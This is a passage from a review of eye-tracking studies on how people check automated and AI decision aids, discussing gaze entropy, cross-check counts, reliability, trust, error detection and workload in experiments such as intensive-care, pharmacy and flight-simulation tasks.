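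Reliability had no detectable effect on SGE, even though people's attention shifted between tasks. Calculated from the average number of fixations on each task, SGE comes to 1.90 bits with reliable automation and 1.91 with unreliable automation. With reliable automation, people looked less at the steering and more at the other tasks, especially the fuel tanks, which received 513 fixations, compared with 366 with unreliable automation. Their gaze was spread about as evenly in both conditions, but a different task got the largest share. SGE would also stay the same if an operator swapped the time spent on the message and the time spent on the gauges.

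Gaze transition entropy (GTE) and the number of switches between tasks were both lower with reliable automation. Total fixations barely changed, so a smaller share of fixations was followed by a switch with reliable automation (about 29%) than with unreliable automation (about 38%). If the transition matrix included self-transitions, this difference alone could lower GTE. Stasch and Mack also gave participants feedback scores that rewarded frequent switching under one set of instructions and infrequent switching under the other, so the counts are a poor guide to how often people would switch without those instructions and scores.

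### Experiments in which reliability made little difference

Foroughi and colleagues had 96 people monitor three automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. The break-even calculation implies that a display wrong in 30% of cases deserves much more attention than one wrong in 5%. But participants divided their attention about equally among the three throughout the experiment, and their ability to detect failures hardly varied with reliability.

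The researchers interpret this as system-wide trust, meaning that people form one opinion of the whole set of displays and apply it to each display. If so, whether reliability affects gaze depends partly on the design of the experiment. People may adapt to the reliability of an aid they use alone, but to the average reliability of aids they use together. Testing aids side by side is useful for answering a practical question about control rooms, but a null result from such a test does not show that people would check a 70% reliable aid and a 95% reliable aid equally if they used each alone.

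Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, found no detectable effect with a single AI aid. Their participants looked at a picture of a stack of coloured blocks and worked out how it would look from above or below. After they filled in four squares of the answer grid, an AI suggestion for the whole grid appeared. The analysis covered 35 people, each of whom saw 10 suggestions from an AI of high, medium or low accuracy.

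Cao and Huang measured accuracy as the proportion of correct squares, which was 100%, 97.5% and 49.4% for the three AIs. But the medium-accuracy AI made one mistake in each of four suggestions out of 10, and the low-accuracy AI made several in every suggestion, so the proportion of fully correct suggestions was 100%, 60% and 0%. Accuracy by square is useful if people can correct one square at a time, and accuracy by suggestion if they can only accept or reject a whole suggestion.

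The gaze index was the share of viewing time that people spent looking at the AI's suggestion. In the second half of the period after the suggestion appeared, the index averaged 18% for the high- and medium-accuracy AIs and 14% for the low-accuracy one. The overall difference between groups was not significant (p = 0.487), but with only 10 to 14 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

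It is also unclear whether the index should rise or fall, because people who copy a good suggestion have to look at it, and so do people who search a bad one for mistakes. Gaze transitions could help separate copying from checking. Moves between the suggestion and the picture would be cross-checks, because the picture contains the raw data, while moves between the suggestion and the answer grid could be copying. The same recordings could probably supply both counts.

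Cao and Huang report in their abstract a "strong positive correlation" between looking at the suggestion and agreeing with it. The correlation was 0.19 for both the top and bottom views, so differences in gaze accounted for less than 4% of the variation in agreement. The calculation treated each trial as a separate observation, although every person contributed several. Agreement is also weak evidence of reliance when the AI is always right, because someone who ignored it and solved the puzzle correctly would agree with it completely.

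### Trust as the supposed link

Many researchers explain the effect of reliability through trust, the attitude that an aid will help someone reach their goals in an uncertain situation. On this account, people trust a reliable aid more and so feel less need to look. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* reports that researchers usually interpret more frequent looks at the automation's process, task or outcomes as a sign of less trust, but that results for measures based on where and in what pattern the eyes move are inconsistent. Lee and Gutzwiller reviewed 22 articles in 2025 and found the expected negative relation between trust and looking in only about half.

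Part of the inconsistency may arise because studies measure looks at different things. Cao and Huang predicted that people who trusted the AI more would look at its suggestion more, which is the opposite of the usual prediction. Both predictions are plausible, because Cao and Huang measured looks at a recommendation, while monitoring studies usually measure looks at the process the automation controls. If an article reports only "gaze on the automation", readers cannot tell which relation to expect.

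Trust can also change without a matching change in gaze. Self-reported trust differed greatly between Cao and Huang's three groups, but their share of viewing time on the suggestion did not. People may check an aid they trust because glancing at the evidence takes almost no effort, or may not check one they distrust because they have no time.

Wang and colleagues tried to detect miscalibrated trust directly. Their 10 participants decided whether to accept alerts about suspicious targets on a map, making 30 decisions with each of four systems, which were nominally 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% reliable. The researchers told participants the system's reliability before each session and collected trust ratings after every six decisions. They used a model of how trust develops to fill in the ratings between questionnaires, then trained a classifier to infer each person's trust state from eye movements.

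The classifier identified 88% of the segments labelled under-trust but only 51% of those labelled over-trust, the state more closely associated with complacency. Its two most informative features were the ratio of saccade time to fixation time and total saccade time. Neither feature depends on where a person looked, so they cannot distinguish a cross-check between the alert and the map from a search of the map for new targets. Wang and colleagues report how well such features predicted trust states, but not how each feature changed as reliability rose from 50% to 90%.

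The labels also make the results hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues converted both trust and reliability to scores out of 100, and called trust calibrated if it was within 5% of reliability. A trust score of 60 therefore counts as over-trust when the system is 50% reliable and under-trust when it is 90% reliable. If people's eyes move differently with a poor system, the classifier can appear to detect miscalibration when it has only learned to tell the systems apart. A score of 60 on a questionnaire also doesn't mean someone expects the system to be right 60% of the time.

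Trust and gaze can also change over time while an aid's reliability stays the same. In *Automation to Autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025), 75 people did a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of a signalling aid that was 70% reliable throughout. Over three sessions, participants came to trust the aid's performance more and looked at the monitoring task less. Describing the aid as automation or as an autonomous agent made no difference to these trends.

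This fits the idea that trust reduces looking, but both trends could also come from practice. People may learn to read the display with fewer looks while they learn how well the aid performs. Sato and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure helps people match their trust to what the system can do. Their data can't show how much looking would have been best, and by the break-even example, an aid with 70% reliability would be worth checking on every recommendation in every session. Looking doesn't always decline with experience. In Onnasch and colleagues' experiment, the gauges' share of fixations rose in the last block.

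In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from an earlier experiment by Sato's group. GTE was higher in people with more performance-based trust, meaning trust in what the aid does. It was not credibly related to trust in how the aid works (process-based) or in the intentions behind it (purpose-based). This complicates the use of GTE as a measure of vigilance, because if unpredictable gaze were a sign of careful checking, people who trusted the aid more should have had lower GTE.

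The interpretation depends on how the areas of interest were defined. Cui and colleagues, who also analysed data from Sato's group, put the signal light and the gauges it monitored in one area. If Yamani and colleagues also used one area per task, their GTE does not include cross-checks between the light and the gauges.

In that case, the positive relation between trust and GTE is easy to explain. A person who distrusts the signal light might alternate between steering and the gauges, which gives a GTE of zero. Someone who trusts it might look from steering to the gauges half the time and to the radio the other half, returning to steering each time, which gives a GTE of 0.5 bits even though the gauges receive half as many visits. The relation could easily reverse in another experiment. In Stasch and Mack's study, reliable automation went with higher trust and lower GTE.

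### Counting cross-checks at two levels of reliability

Few gaze studies report cross-checks separately for aids of different reliability. The experiments above that varied reliability used other indices.

| Experiment | Reliability | What the index measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and Sarter | 50%, 95% | Visits to the automation and time spent looking at it |
| Onnasch and colleagues | 68.75% to 93.75% | Each task's share of viewing time and fixations |
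| Stasch and Mack | 50%, 100% | Fixations on each task, switches between tasks, SGE and GTE |
| Foroughi and colleagues | 70%, 85%, 95% | Spread of attention over three displays |
| Cao and Huang | 0%, 60%, 100% of suggestions | Share of viewing time on the suggestion |
| Wang and colleagues | 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% | Saccade and fixation features used to predict trust |

There is good evidence that people sometimes look less at reliable automation, but much less evidence on whether they compare its recommendations with the underlying data less often. Researchers can test this with the task in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, in which a simulated system classifies satellite data by whether they show troops and is right 67% or 84% of the time. Participants can accept the classification or open a review screen that shows three pieces of satellite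 data and the system's stated confidence.

The number of reviews per classification is easy to log, but participants may open the screen only to read the confidence statement. An eye tracker could show whether they looked at the data if the classification, the confidence statement and each piece of data had separate areas. The analyst should count the confidence statement as part of the recommendation, because it comes from the aid and isn't an independent check on the aid's answer.

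Even with the right areas, averages over a whole session can be misleading. Suppose an operator makes three cross-checks when a recommendation is right and five when it is wrong, whichever aid is in use. The average is 4 cross-checks per recommendation with a 50% reliable aid and 3.1 with a 95% reliable one, a drop of more than a fifth, although the operator would treat any given recommendation the same way with either aid.

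The solution is to compare checking only on cases that both aids get right. In a set of 40 cases, the 50% reliable aid is right on 20 and the 95% reliable aid on 38. Researchers can choose which cases each aid gets wrong so that the 20 are all among the 38, then compare cross-checks and coverage on those 20. A separate group of participants should use each aid, or the same participants should use the two aids on matched sets of cases, so that nobody sees a case twice.

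Researchers should also fix the number of errors instead of letting the software generate them at random. If a 95% reliable aid has an independent 5% chance of error on each of 20 cases, about 36% of participants will never see it make a mistake. These participants experience a perfect aid, so researchers can't use their gaze data to measure how people respond to 95% reliability. The first error should come at the same point for everyone using the same aid, because one early failure changed checking so much in the AutoCAMS experiments.

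If each participant uses both aids, half should start with the more reliable one. This balances the effects of practice. Otherwise, a decline like the one Sato and colleagues observed could look like an effect of reliability. People may still carry over habits from one aid to the next, so researchers should also separately analyse the data from the aid each participant used first.

Comparisons of GTE also need the same number of transitions from each condition. Otherwise, people who look around less with the more reliable aid will seem more predictable simply because their records are shorter.

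Finally, researchers can compare checking with the break-even policy, not just measure whether checking fell. Suppose an operator has complete coverage for 70% of recommendations from a 95% reliable aid and 40% from a 99% reliable aid. With the original costs, the operator should check every recommendation from the 95% reliable aid and none from the 99% reliable one. The operator therefore checks the first aid too little, losing an average of 0.9 points per case, and the second too much, losing an average of 0.4 points per case.

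## Telling what happens when one recommendation is wrong

An operator may check a 50% reliable aid more than a 95% reliable one because of what they have learned about each aid over many cases. If the same operator looks around more on the one case in 20 where the better aid is wrong, something about that case must have prompted the extra looks, because the aid's track record is the same for the other 19.

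The two results are easy to mix up because in both, people look more when the aid does worse. But an operator who has just read "The coolant pump has failed" doesn't yet know whether the message is right. Unless the message is implausible or the case is unusually hard, the operator has no reason to look more until they see something that conflicts with it. Extra looks that begin at that point result from detecting the error, so they can't have caused the detection.

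### Splitting the record

Suppose the message is wrong because the flow sensor has broken, so only the steady temperature reading shows the error. The table compares three responses to this case with one response to a real pump failure. R is again the message, D1 the flow gauge and D2 the temperature gauge.

| Case and outcome | Path of gaze | Cross-checks in total | Cross-checks up to the first look at D2 |
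|---|---|---|---|
| Message right, operator accepts | R D1 R D2 R | 4 | 3 |
| Message wrong, operator notices and rejects | R D1 R D2 R D2 R D1 R | 8 | 3 |
| Message wrong, operator misses the conflict and accepts | R D1 R D2 R | 4 | 3 |
| Message wrong, operator accepts without looking at D2 | R D1 R | 2 | never looked |

The operator who caught the error made twice as many cross-checks as the one who looked at the steady reading and missed its meaning. The two records are identical up to the first look at the temperature gauge. The four extra cross-checks came after that, probably because the operator had noticed the conflict and wanted to be sure. An analyst who saw only the totals might conclude instead that more thorough checking led to the rejection.

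To separate how people check from how they respond to a possible error, the analyst can split each record at the first moment when the person has looked at both the recommendation and the evidence against it. This is usually their first look at the evidence, but if they studied the evidence beforehand, it is when they read the recommendation. Only the part before the split shows how the person checked before they could have known about the error. When the recommendation is right, the analyst splits the record at the first look at the gauge that would have exposed a mistake, so that the two kinds of case are comparable.

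The split is also a test of the materials. If the right and wrong cases are otherwise alike, gaze before the split should be about the same in both, because people have not yet seen anything that differs. If it isn't, the wrong cases probably differ in some other way, such as having less plausible messages.

Cross-checks before the split are a poor measure of thoroughness, however, since repeated looks at the flow gauge raise the count. A better measure is whether each person looked at the contradicting evidence before deciding, and how soon. The analysis has to include people who never looked at it, because leaving them out of the average time to first look makes the group seem more careful than it was. One way to include them is to plot the percentage of people who have looked at the gauge by each second after the message appears. If some people decide without looking, the curve levels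 off below 100%.

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) reports where people looked while inspecting moulds for faults with an AI's help. When the AI missed a fault, they looked at the fault in about 68% of trials if the AI normally highlighted what it found, and in about 69% if it gave no highlights. So in nearly a third of these trials, people never looked directly at the evidence that the AI was wrong. When the AI highlighted the wrong place, they spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds without highlights. A misplaced highlight may therefore end the search before people reach the real fault.

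People do not always detect an error when they first look at the evidence. In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) used a webcam to track the gaze of 59 people as they judged whether AI had altered each of a series of pictures. They looked at the altered region in 81% of the trials that had one. They spent much more of their viewing time on large alterations than on small ones, partly because large alterations covered more of the picture. But whether they recognised an alteration depended mainly on how plausible it was. For example, a toaster in place of a dog was easier to recognise as fake than a cat in the same place.

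Someone might therefore look at the temperature gauge twice before realising what it means. Looks before the split happen before the person notices the conflict, unless they read the gauge from the corner of their eye, but later looks can be further checking, a reaction to the conflict or both.

### Hard cases draw more looks too

Han and colleagues found that when the AI's advice was right, people reading chest X-rays moved their gaze between the advice and the image at least a third less often than when it was wrong, and spent about a quarter less time on the image. But every participant saw the same advice with a given X-ray, so these differences may have arisen because the six X-rays with wrong advice were harder to read. The researchers adjusted for difficulty, but only with a coarse rating.

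In the same experiment, when the advice was wrong, people who could open the card of cues made about 2.5 more moves per trial between advice and image than people without it. They also correctly rejected the advice in 56.5% of trials, against 51.2% without the card. Per 100 trials, that is 248 more moves and about five more rejections, so if the additional rejections caused the additional moves, each rejection would have had to produce nearly 50. More likely, the card prompted people to look back at the image, and most of the extra looks probably did not change the decision.

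Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, showed people simple shapes with labels that supposedly came from an AI. They asked people to judge the order of events on the screen and used the answers to estimate how people divided their attention. The division depended on how hard the shapes were to categorise, not on whether the labels were right. Wrong labels lowered people's overall capacity to attend, but this didn't seem to help them judge the labels. The method measures attention without eye movements, so results for gaze might differ.

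Researchers can control for the difficulty of each case by showing it with correct advice to half the participants and with incorrect advice to the other half. Difficulty then can't explain a difference between the two conditions.

### Unsafe advice in intensive care

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) studied 38 doctors in a simulated hospital room with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor and a paper chart. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors assessed each patient and prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw the AI's recommended doses and could change their own. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were dangerous, such as a drastic increase in the blood pressure drug for a patient with leaky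 heart valves.

The doctors would have stopped 83% of the AI's unsafe doses and 29% of its safe ones if the doses had been about to go to the patient automatically. The 19 doctors with gaze data made an average of 960 fixations on the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe, 37% more than the 700 they made when it was safe. However, they did not look detectably more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice.

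Counting looks at the recommendation would suggest that the doctors examined unsafe advice much more closely than safe advice. Counting cross-checks would probably show little difference, and an analyst might conclude that the doctors hadn't verified the advice at all. The researchers report fixations on each area rather than transitions, but more trips to the chart should have produced more fixations on it. Coverage counted from the moment the doctors entered the room could be complete for both safe and unsafe advice.

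Festor and colleagues interpret the lack of extra looks at the clinical sources as showing no outward desire to "debug" the advice. But the doctors had already examined the patient and chosen a dose. They could compare the AI's dose with their own from memory, and if the AI's was far too high, rereading the chart would have added little. The records are split at the moment the doctor reads the AI's dose, so all of the extra fixations come after it. These fixations may show that the doctors were surprised, but not how carefully they would have checked the advice without a prior opinion. To test this, researchers could show the recommendation to some of the doctors before they assess the patient.

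The extra fixations on the AI's screen are also ambiguous, because the screen showed four explanations of the advice, which might have helped doctors find the mistake. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the same gaze data in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* and found that the recommendation itself drew most of the extra fixations. The explanations averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small to detect with 19 doctors. The researchers also found no strong evidence that the number of fixations was related to how far the AI's advice changed a doctor's dose.

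Doctors asked for a second opinion in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. Asking a senior colleague may be a better check than looking at the monitor again, but these gaze measures would miss it because they only count looks at the defined areas.

It would also help to measure directly how far each doctor disagreed with the AI. The doctors would have stopped more than a quarter of the safe recommendations, so many evidently disagreed with advice that the researchers considered safe. Because each doctor had already prescribed a dose, an analyst could calculate how far it was from the AI's and test whether larger gaps led to more looks. The size of the gap would probably explain gaze better than the label "safe" or "unsafe", which the doctors never saw.

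### Pharmacists and false alarms

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 30 pharmacists each made 200 checks of filled medicine bottles. They compared a photograph of the pills in the bottle with a reference image, then accepted or rejected the bottle. For 100 of the checks, an AI panel showed whether features such as the pills' colour and shape matched. Half the pharmacists also saw a histogram of the AI's certainty.

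When the AI regions were present, they received 19% to 26% of fixations. Tsai and colleagues describe a decrease in fixations on the original images in their discussion, but their results show no drop in the number of these fixations.

| Average fixations per check | No AI | Match panel | Match panel and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the filled bottle | 4.44 | 4.33 | 5.14 |
| Reference image | 2.47 | 2.38 | 2.45 |

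The pharmacists looked at the AI's output in addition to the raw data. The raw data's share of fixations fell only because total fixations rose, so an analyst who used the share alone could have wrongly concluded that they were checking less.

The pharmacists looked longer at both images when the advice was wrong. Their median viewing time on the filled bottle was 1.30 seconds when the advice was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right. On the reference image, the medians were 0.54 and 0.41 seconds. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) gives details of the same trial that suggest explanations other than more careful checking.

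Of the 18 wrong recommendations each pharmacist saw, 16 were false alarms, in which the AI advised rejecting a correctly filled bottle. A pharmacist who gets this advice has to keep looking for a mismatch until they are satisfied that there isn't one. Decisions on these bottles took an average of 7.6 seconds with the histogram and 9.3 without it, longer than for any other kind of advice shown in the same format. The longer viewing times therefore mostly reflect responses to false alarms.

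The AI made the more dangerous error, approving the wrong medicine, only twice per pharmacist. The 15 pharmacists with the histogram caught 25 of 30 such errors (83.3%), and the 15 without it caught 23 of 30 (76.7%). With so few cases, the trial can't show much about how people look at the evidence when an AI wrongly approves a medicine.

The pictures in the wrong-advice cases may also have been harder to identify. The researchers took them from images that the AI had misidentified, and people may find the same pills difficult. The checks without AI used different bottles, so they don't show how long the pharmacists would have looked at the same pictures without advice. Tsai and colleagues also excluded unusually long viewing times as likely measurement errors, and some of these may have come from the most careful checks.

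Splitting these records would be difficult. Neither image alone shows whether the pills match, so the split would come once the pharmacist had looked at both images and the AI's panel. A typical check had only about four fixations on the filled bottle and two on the reference image, so there would be very little to analyse before that point.

### Why a threshold can fail on wrong advice

In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote correct and incorrect advice for every claim, matched in length and format. Each of the 54 participants read 12 claims with supporting evidence and judged whether the claims were true. Four claims came without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice.

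With correct advice, participants fixated less often on the claim and evidence, and reported less mental effort, than without advice. With incorrect advice, they fixated there more often than with correct advice. Sun and colleagues describe gaze with correct advice as more efficient, and the accuracy of participants' decisions supports this. They were right 77% of the time with correct advice, 78% with none and 82% with incorrect advice, with no detectable difference. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 100% with correct advice and 0% with incorrect advice, so participants must have relied heavily on their own judgement, and the drop in fixations doesn't mean they had stopped checking.

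Sun and colleagues also trained models to predict participants' mental effort, confidence and accuracy from their gaze. The relation between gaze and these outcomes changed with the advice. In models that also used background information about each person, looks at the advice were important for predicting accuracy when the advice was correct, while looks at the claim and evidence ranked higher when it was incorrect.

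The evidence for this shift is fairly weak, because the models did not predict accuracy well. Most of the gaze-only models were right about 79% of the time, but a model that always predicted a correct answer would have done as well, because participants answered correctly in about 79% of trials. These models scored between 0.49 and 0.62 across all trials on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions of effort and confidence were somewhat better, at up to 0.70.

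Even so, the differences in gaze suggest that a threshold set on correct advice may not work on incorrect advice. Suppose that when the pump message is right, operators who read both gauges make at least four cross-checks and those who skip the temperature gauge make two. A threshold of four separates the two groups. When the message is wrong, one operator finds it odd, looks back and forth between the message and the flow gauge, and accepts it after four cross-checks without ever looking at the temperature. Another goes straight to the temperature gauge, sees that it is steady and rejects the message after one cross-check. The threshold misclassifies both operators, because the temperature reading was the decisive evidence and only the second operator checked it.

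When wrong recommendations are rare, a threshold can perform poorly on them and still have high overall accuracy. With a 95% reliable aid, a threshold that classifies 93% of cases correctly when the advice is right, but only half when it is wrong, has an overall accuracy of 91%. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations, and to include enough wrong ones to estimate the second figure, since at 95% reliability only 10 of 200 cases would have wrong advice.

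Sun and colleagues suggest giving such models information about the AI's advice, including whether it is correct. This is possible in an experiment, but a system in use can't identify which of its recommendations are wrong. A measure taken before the split can be interpreted without that information. For example, whether an operator has looked at the temperature gauge yet means the same thing whether the message is right or wrong.

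## Allowing for time pressure and workload

An operator who accepts the pump message without looking at the temperature gauge may have trusted the aid or run out of time. Cross-check counts are also ambiguous. Suppose an operator makes eight cross-checks when a case lasts 20 seconds and five when it lasts 10. The count per case has fallen by more than a third, but the rate has risen from 24 to 30 per minute, so whether the operator appears to be checking less or more depends on which measure is used.

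The operator may not be checking any differently. If they always make five cross-checks in the first 10 seconds and three in the next 10, ending the case after 10 seconds raises their average rate because it leaves out the slower half.

The rate per minute can also fall without any change in behaviour. Another operator might spend the first four seconds reading the message and then make a cross-check every two seconds.

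| | Operator who compares most at the start | Operator who reads the message first |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-checks in a 20-second case | 8 (24 per minute) | 8 (24 per minute) |
| Cross-checks in a 10-second case | 5 (30 per minute) | 3 (18 per minute) |
| Cross-checks in the first 10 seconds of a 20-second case | 5 | 3 |

Each operator is equally willing to check at both paces, but only comparing the 10-second case with the first 10 seconds of the 20-second case shows this.

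### Choosing a denominator

Each way of counting answers a different question.

| Index | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Cross-checks per case | How much comparing went into each decision? |
| Cross-checks per minute | How quickly did the person go back and forth while the case was open? |
| Cross-checks in the first 10 seconds | Did the person check differently over the same stretch of time? |
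| Cross-checks per minute of looking at the message or gauges | How much did the person compare while attending to the aid? |

The number of cross-checks per case matters most for safety, because a wrong message is just as dangerous when the operator has a good reason to hurry. The rate per minute of attention to the aid is useful when the operator has another task. If a case lasts 10 seconds and the operator spends four of them steering a vehicle, three cross-checks amount to 18 per minute of the case but 30 per minute of attention to the aid.

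Dividing coverage by time is usually a mistake, since the operator needs both gauges however long the case lasts. An experiment on airport security shows how misleading the result can be. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 people look for guns and knives in X-rays of bags, with a limit of either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. Participants saw each whole image for a fifth of a second, then could see only a small part at a time by moving a window over it with the mouse.

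When a bag contained no weapon, people with the shorter time limit uncovered less of the image before deciding, but they uncovered it about 50% faster (13.8% of the image per second, compared with about 9.3%). Speed alone would therefore suggest a more vigorous search, even though they based their decisions on less evidence. Overall accuracy was 83.7% with the shorter limit and 90.4% with the longer one.

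When a bag contained a weapon, the time limit made no detectable difference to how much people uncovered, probably because they could stop as soon as they found the weapon. People can also stop early when a pump message is wrong, so the effect of pacing on coverage should be easiest to see when the message is right.

Shorter cases also lower estimated gaze transition entropy (GTE), because estimates from few transitions make gaze look more predictable than it is. With four areas, the estimate from a record of 10 transitions is about 0.29 bits lower than the estimate from 20. If the analyst pools 40 such cases at each pace, the gap shrinks to less than 0.01 bits. Pooling doesn't help if gaze really is more predictable at the start of a case, so the analyst should compare the same stretch of time for GTE too.

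### Three kinds of pacing

Researchers can put people under pressure by giving them less time for each case, making a second task harder or interrupting them more often. Less time per case shortens the gaze record, while a harder second task may leave the case open just as long but draw gaze elsewhere for part of that time. An interruption can split a single check into parts.

Suppose a radio call interrupts an operator who has just read the flow gauge. As before, R is the message, D1 the flow gauge, D2 the temperature gauge and O everything else.

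| What happens | Path of gaze | Direct cross-checks |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | R D1 R D2 R | 4 |
| The operator carries on afterwards | R D1 O R D2 R | 3 |
| The operator starts again afterwards | R D1 O R D1 R D2 R | 5 |

Coverage is complete in all three cases. The interruption lowers the cross-check count if the operator remembers the flow reading and raises it if they have to read the gauge again. Researchers studying interruptions therefore need to report coverage as well, and to count separately the cross-checks that pass through O.

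The aid can add to the workload. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators did four simulated flight tasks with automation that could take over some of the work. Their workload was higher when the display showed more about the automation's state and reasons. A researcher who compares a plain recommendation with an explained one may therefore be changing the workload too.

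### When workload raises entropy and when it lowers it

Cui and colleagues studied a harder second task and more frequent interruptions. They reanalysed eye movements from 39 students, each of whom did three simulated flight tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target inside a square, watched four gauges for faults, and followed spoken instructions to change radio frequencies. A signal light warned them of gauge faults. In each 20-minute session, it gave 28 correct warnings and 12 false alarms, a reliability of 70%.

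Every student did one session with easy tracking and one with difficult tracking, in which the target drifted more often. One group heard 4 radio messages per session and the other heard 16.

| Change | GTE | Stationary gaze entropy (SGE) |
|---|---|---|
| From easy to difficult tracking | 0.23 to 0.19 | 0.72 to 0.58 |
| From 4 to 16 messages | 0.19 to 0.22 | 0.58 to 0.72 |

Harder tracking made gaze more predictable, and more messages made it less predictable. The evidence for the effect of tracking is much stronger, partly because the same people did both the easier and harder versions. The data were about 9 times as likely if the number of messages affected gaze transition entropy (GTE) as if it didn't. For tracking difficulty, the ratio was nearly a million.

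The paper reports the same pair of SGE means for both comparisons. This could be a copying error, but the means may be correct, because the reported effect size is also the same for both comparisons (0.21), as expected if the two differences were equal.

The transition matrix shows that students were less likely to look away from the tracking task, or to look from the gauges to the radio, when tracking was difficult. The data favoured no change in how likely they were to look away from the gauges, or to look from the radio to the tracking task. When there were more messages, they were more likely to look away from the radio. The results for the other gaze shifts were inconclusive.

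A GTE of about 0.2 bits is very low, since the maximum for three areas is 1.58 bits when the matrix includes self-transitions. It suggests that gaze nearly always stayed in the same area from one entry in the record to the next. As a rough illustration, if gaze has the same chance of leaving each area and is equally likely to go to either of the others, a 3.1% chance of leaving gives a GTE of 0.23 bits, and a 2.5% chance gives 0.19. The whole effect of difficult tracking could therefore come from people staying longer in one area, even if the next area they looked at was no easier to predict.

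Cui and colleagues consider two explanations for the effect of the messages. Students may have looked at the radio when a message told them to change it, or started checking it more often in anticipation. They favour anticipation because they doubt that 12 extra 30-second messages could have much effect on a measure taken over 20 minutes. But those messages add up to six minutes, or 30% of the session.

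They also argue that looks prompted by a message would be predictable and therefore lower GTE. However, GTE measures only how unpredictable the next area is given the current one, without accounting for when a message starts. A message that draws gaze away from tracking at irregular times can therefore raise GTE even if the student responds to every message in the same way. Simple reactions to the messages could explain the increase.

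### When one area contains both the aid and the evidence

Cui and colleagues grouped the signal light and its gauges into one area, so these results describe how people moved between tasks, not how they checked the aid. A student who read every gauge after each warning could have the same transitions between areas as one who looked only at the light.

If the raw recordings are accurate enough, an analyst can draw new areas around the light and each gauge and count again. The new count might show that cross-checks per warning rose, fell or stayed the same between tasks while GTE fell.

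Even with better areas, this task would be a poor test of checking. After a real warning, students had to press the key for the faulty gauge, but the light didn't show which gauge that was, so they had to look at the gauges whether or not they doubted the warning. A warning that named a gauge would be better, because students could then accept it without looking.

The number of looks needed also differs from that in the pump example. A student can confirm a warning by finding one pointer at the end of its scale, but has to rule out a fault on all four gauges to establish that the warning is false. Measuring coverage of all four gauges would therefore make a sensible early stop after a real warning look like an incomplete check.

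### Looking less without trusting more

Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, found that workload can lead people to look less at an aid's task while also trusting the aid less. Looking less therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people trust the aid more.

The analysis used data from 34 students who tracked a target, managed fuel tanks and watched gauges with a signal light that was 70% reliable. Each student did a 20-minute block with easy tracking and one with difficult tracking. Half had to track more accurately than they had in practice, which gave tracking priority over the other tasks. The other half could track less accurately than they had in practice, which the researchers called equal priority.

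| | Easy tracking | Difficult tracking | Equal priority | Tracking priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the gauge task | 13% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Share of time looking at tracking | 32% | 46% | 27% | 51% |
| Response time to real warnings | 2.83 s | 3.34 s | 2.42 s | 3.75 s |
| Errors on real warnings | 6% | 9% | 3% | 11% |

Participants looked at the gauges less when tracking was difficult and when they were told to prioritise it. The instruction had the larger effect, although the light was equally reliable in every condition. Researchers therefore need to give all participants the same instruction about which task matters most, and to report that instruction.

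When tracking was difficult, students in the equal-priority group looked at the gauges less than when it was easy, and their trust in the light's performance fell from 45.5 to 40.4 on a scale from 5 to 60. In the tracking-priority group, trust was 42.8 at both difficulty levels. There was no clear evidence that the effect of difficulty on looking differed between the groups.

Average trust in the light was almost the same in both groups, even though the tracking-priority group looked at the gauge task least. The shorter looking times therefore can't be taken as a sign of greater trust. Sato and colleagues suggest that busy people see less of what the aid does and so misjudge how well it performs. This can't be the whole explanation, because it would have made the tracking-priority group trust the light less.

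Verification time can mislead in a similar way, because a longer time may not mean more careful checking. People took longer to respond to warnings under the heavier load, but they also looked at the gauge task less and made more errors, so they were probably slower because they were busy tracking.

### What people do with a deadline

Most experiments on deadlines and decision aids measure whether people follow the advice, not how they check it. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), people estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with advice from an AI. Average reliance, on a scale from 0 (no agreement with the AI) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, across 280 estimates in each condition. Confidence barely changed. Under time pressure, people may have compared the advice with the image less often, or compared it just as often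 and given the advice more weight.

People can also follow an aid more often because their own answers are worse. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants judged whether both photographs showed the same person, then saw a simulated face recognition system's decision and could change their answer. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and the researchers told participants so.

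| Time to view the faces | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy | Trials on which people changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

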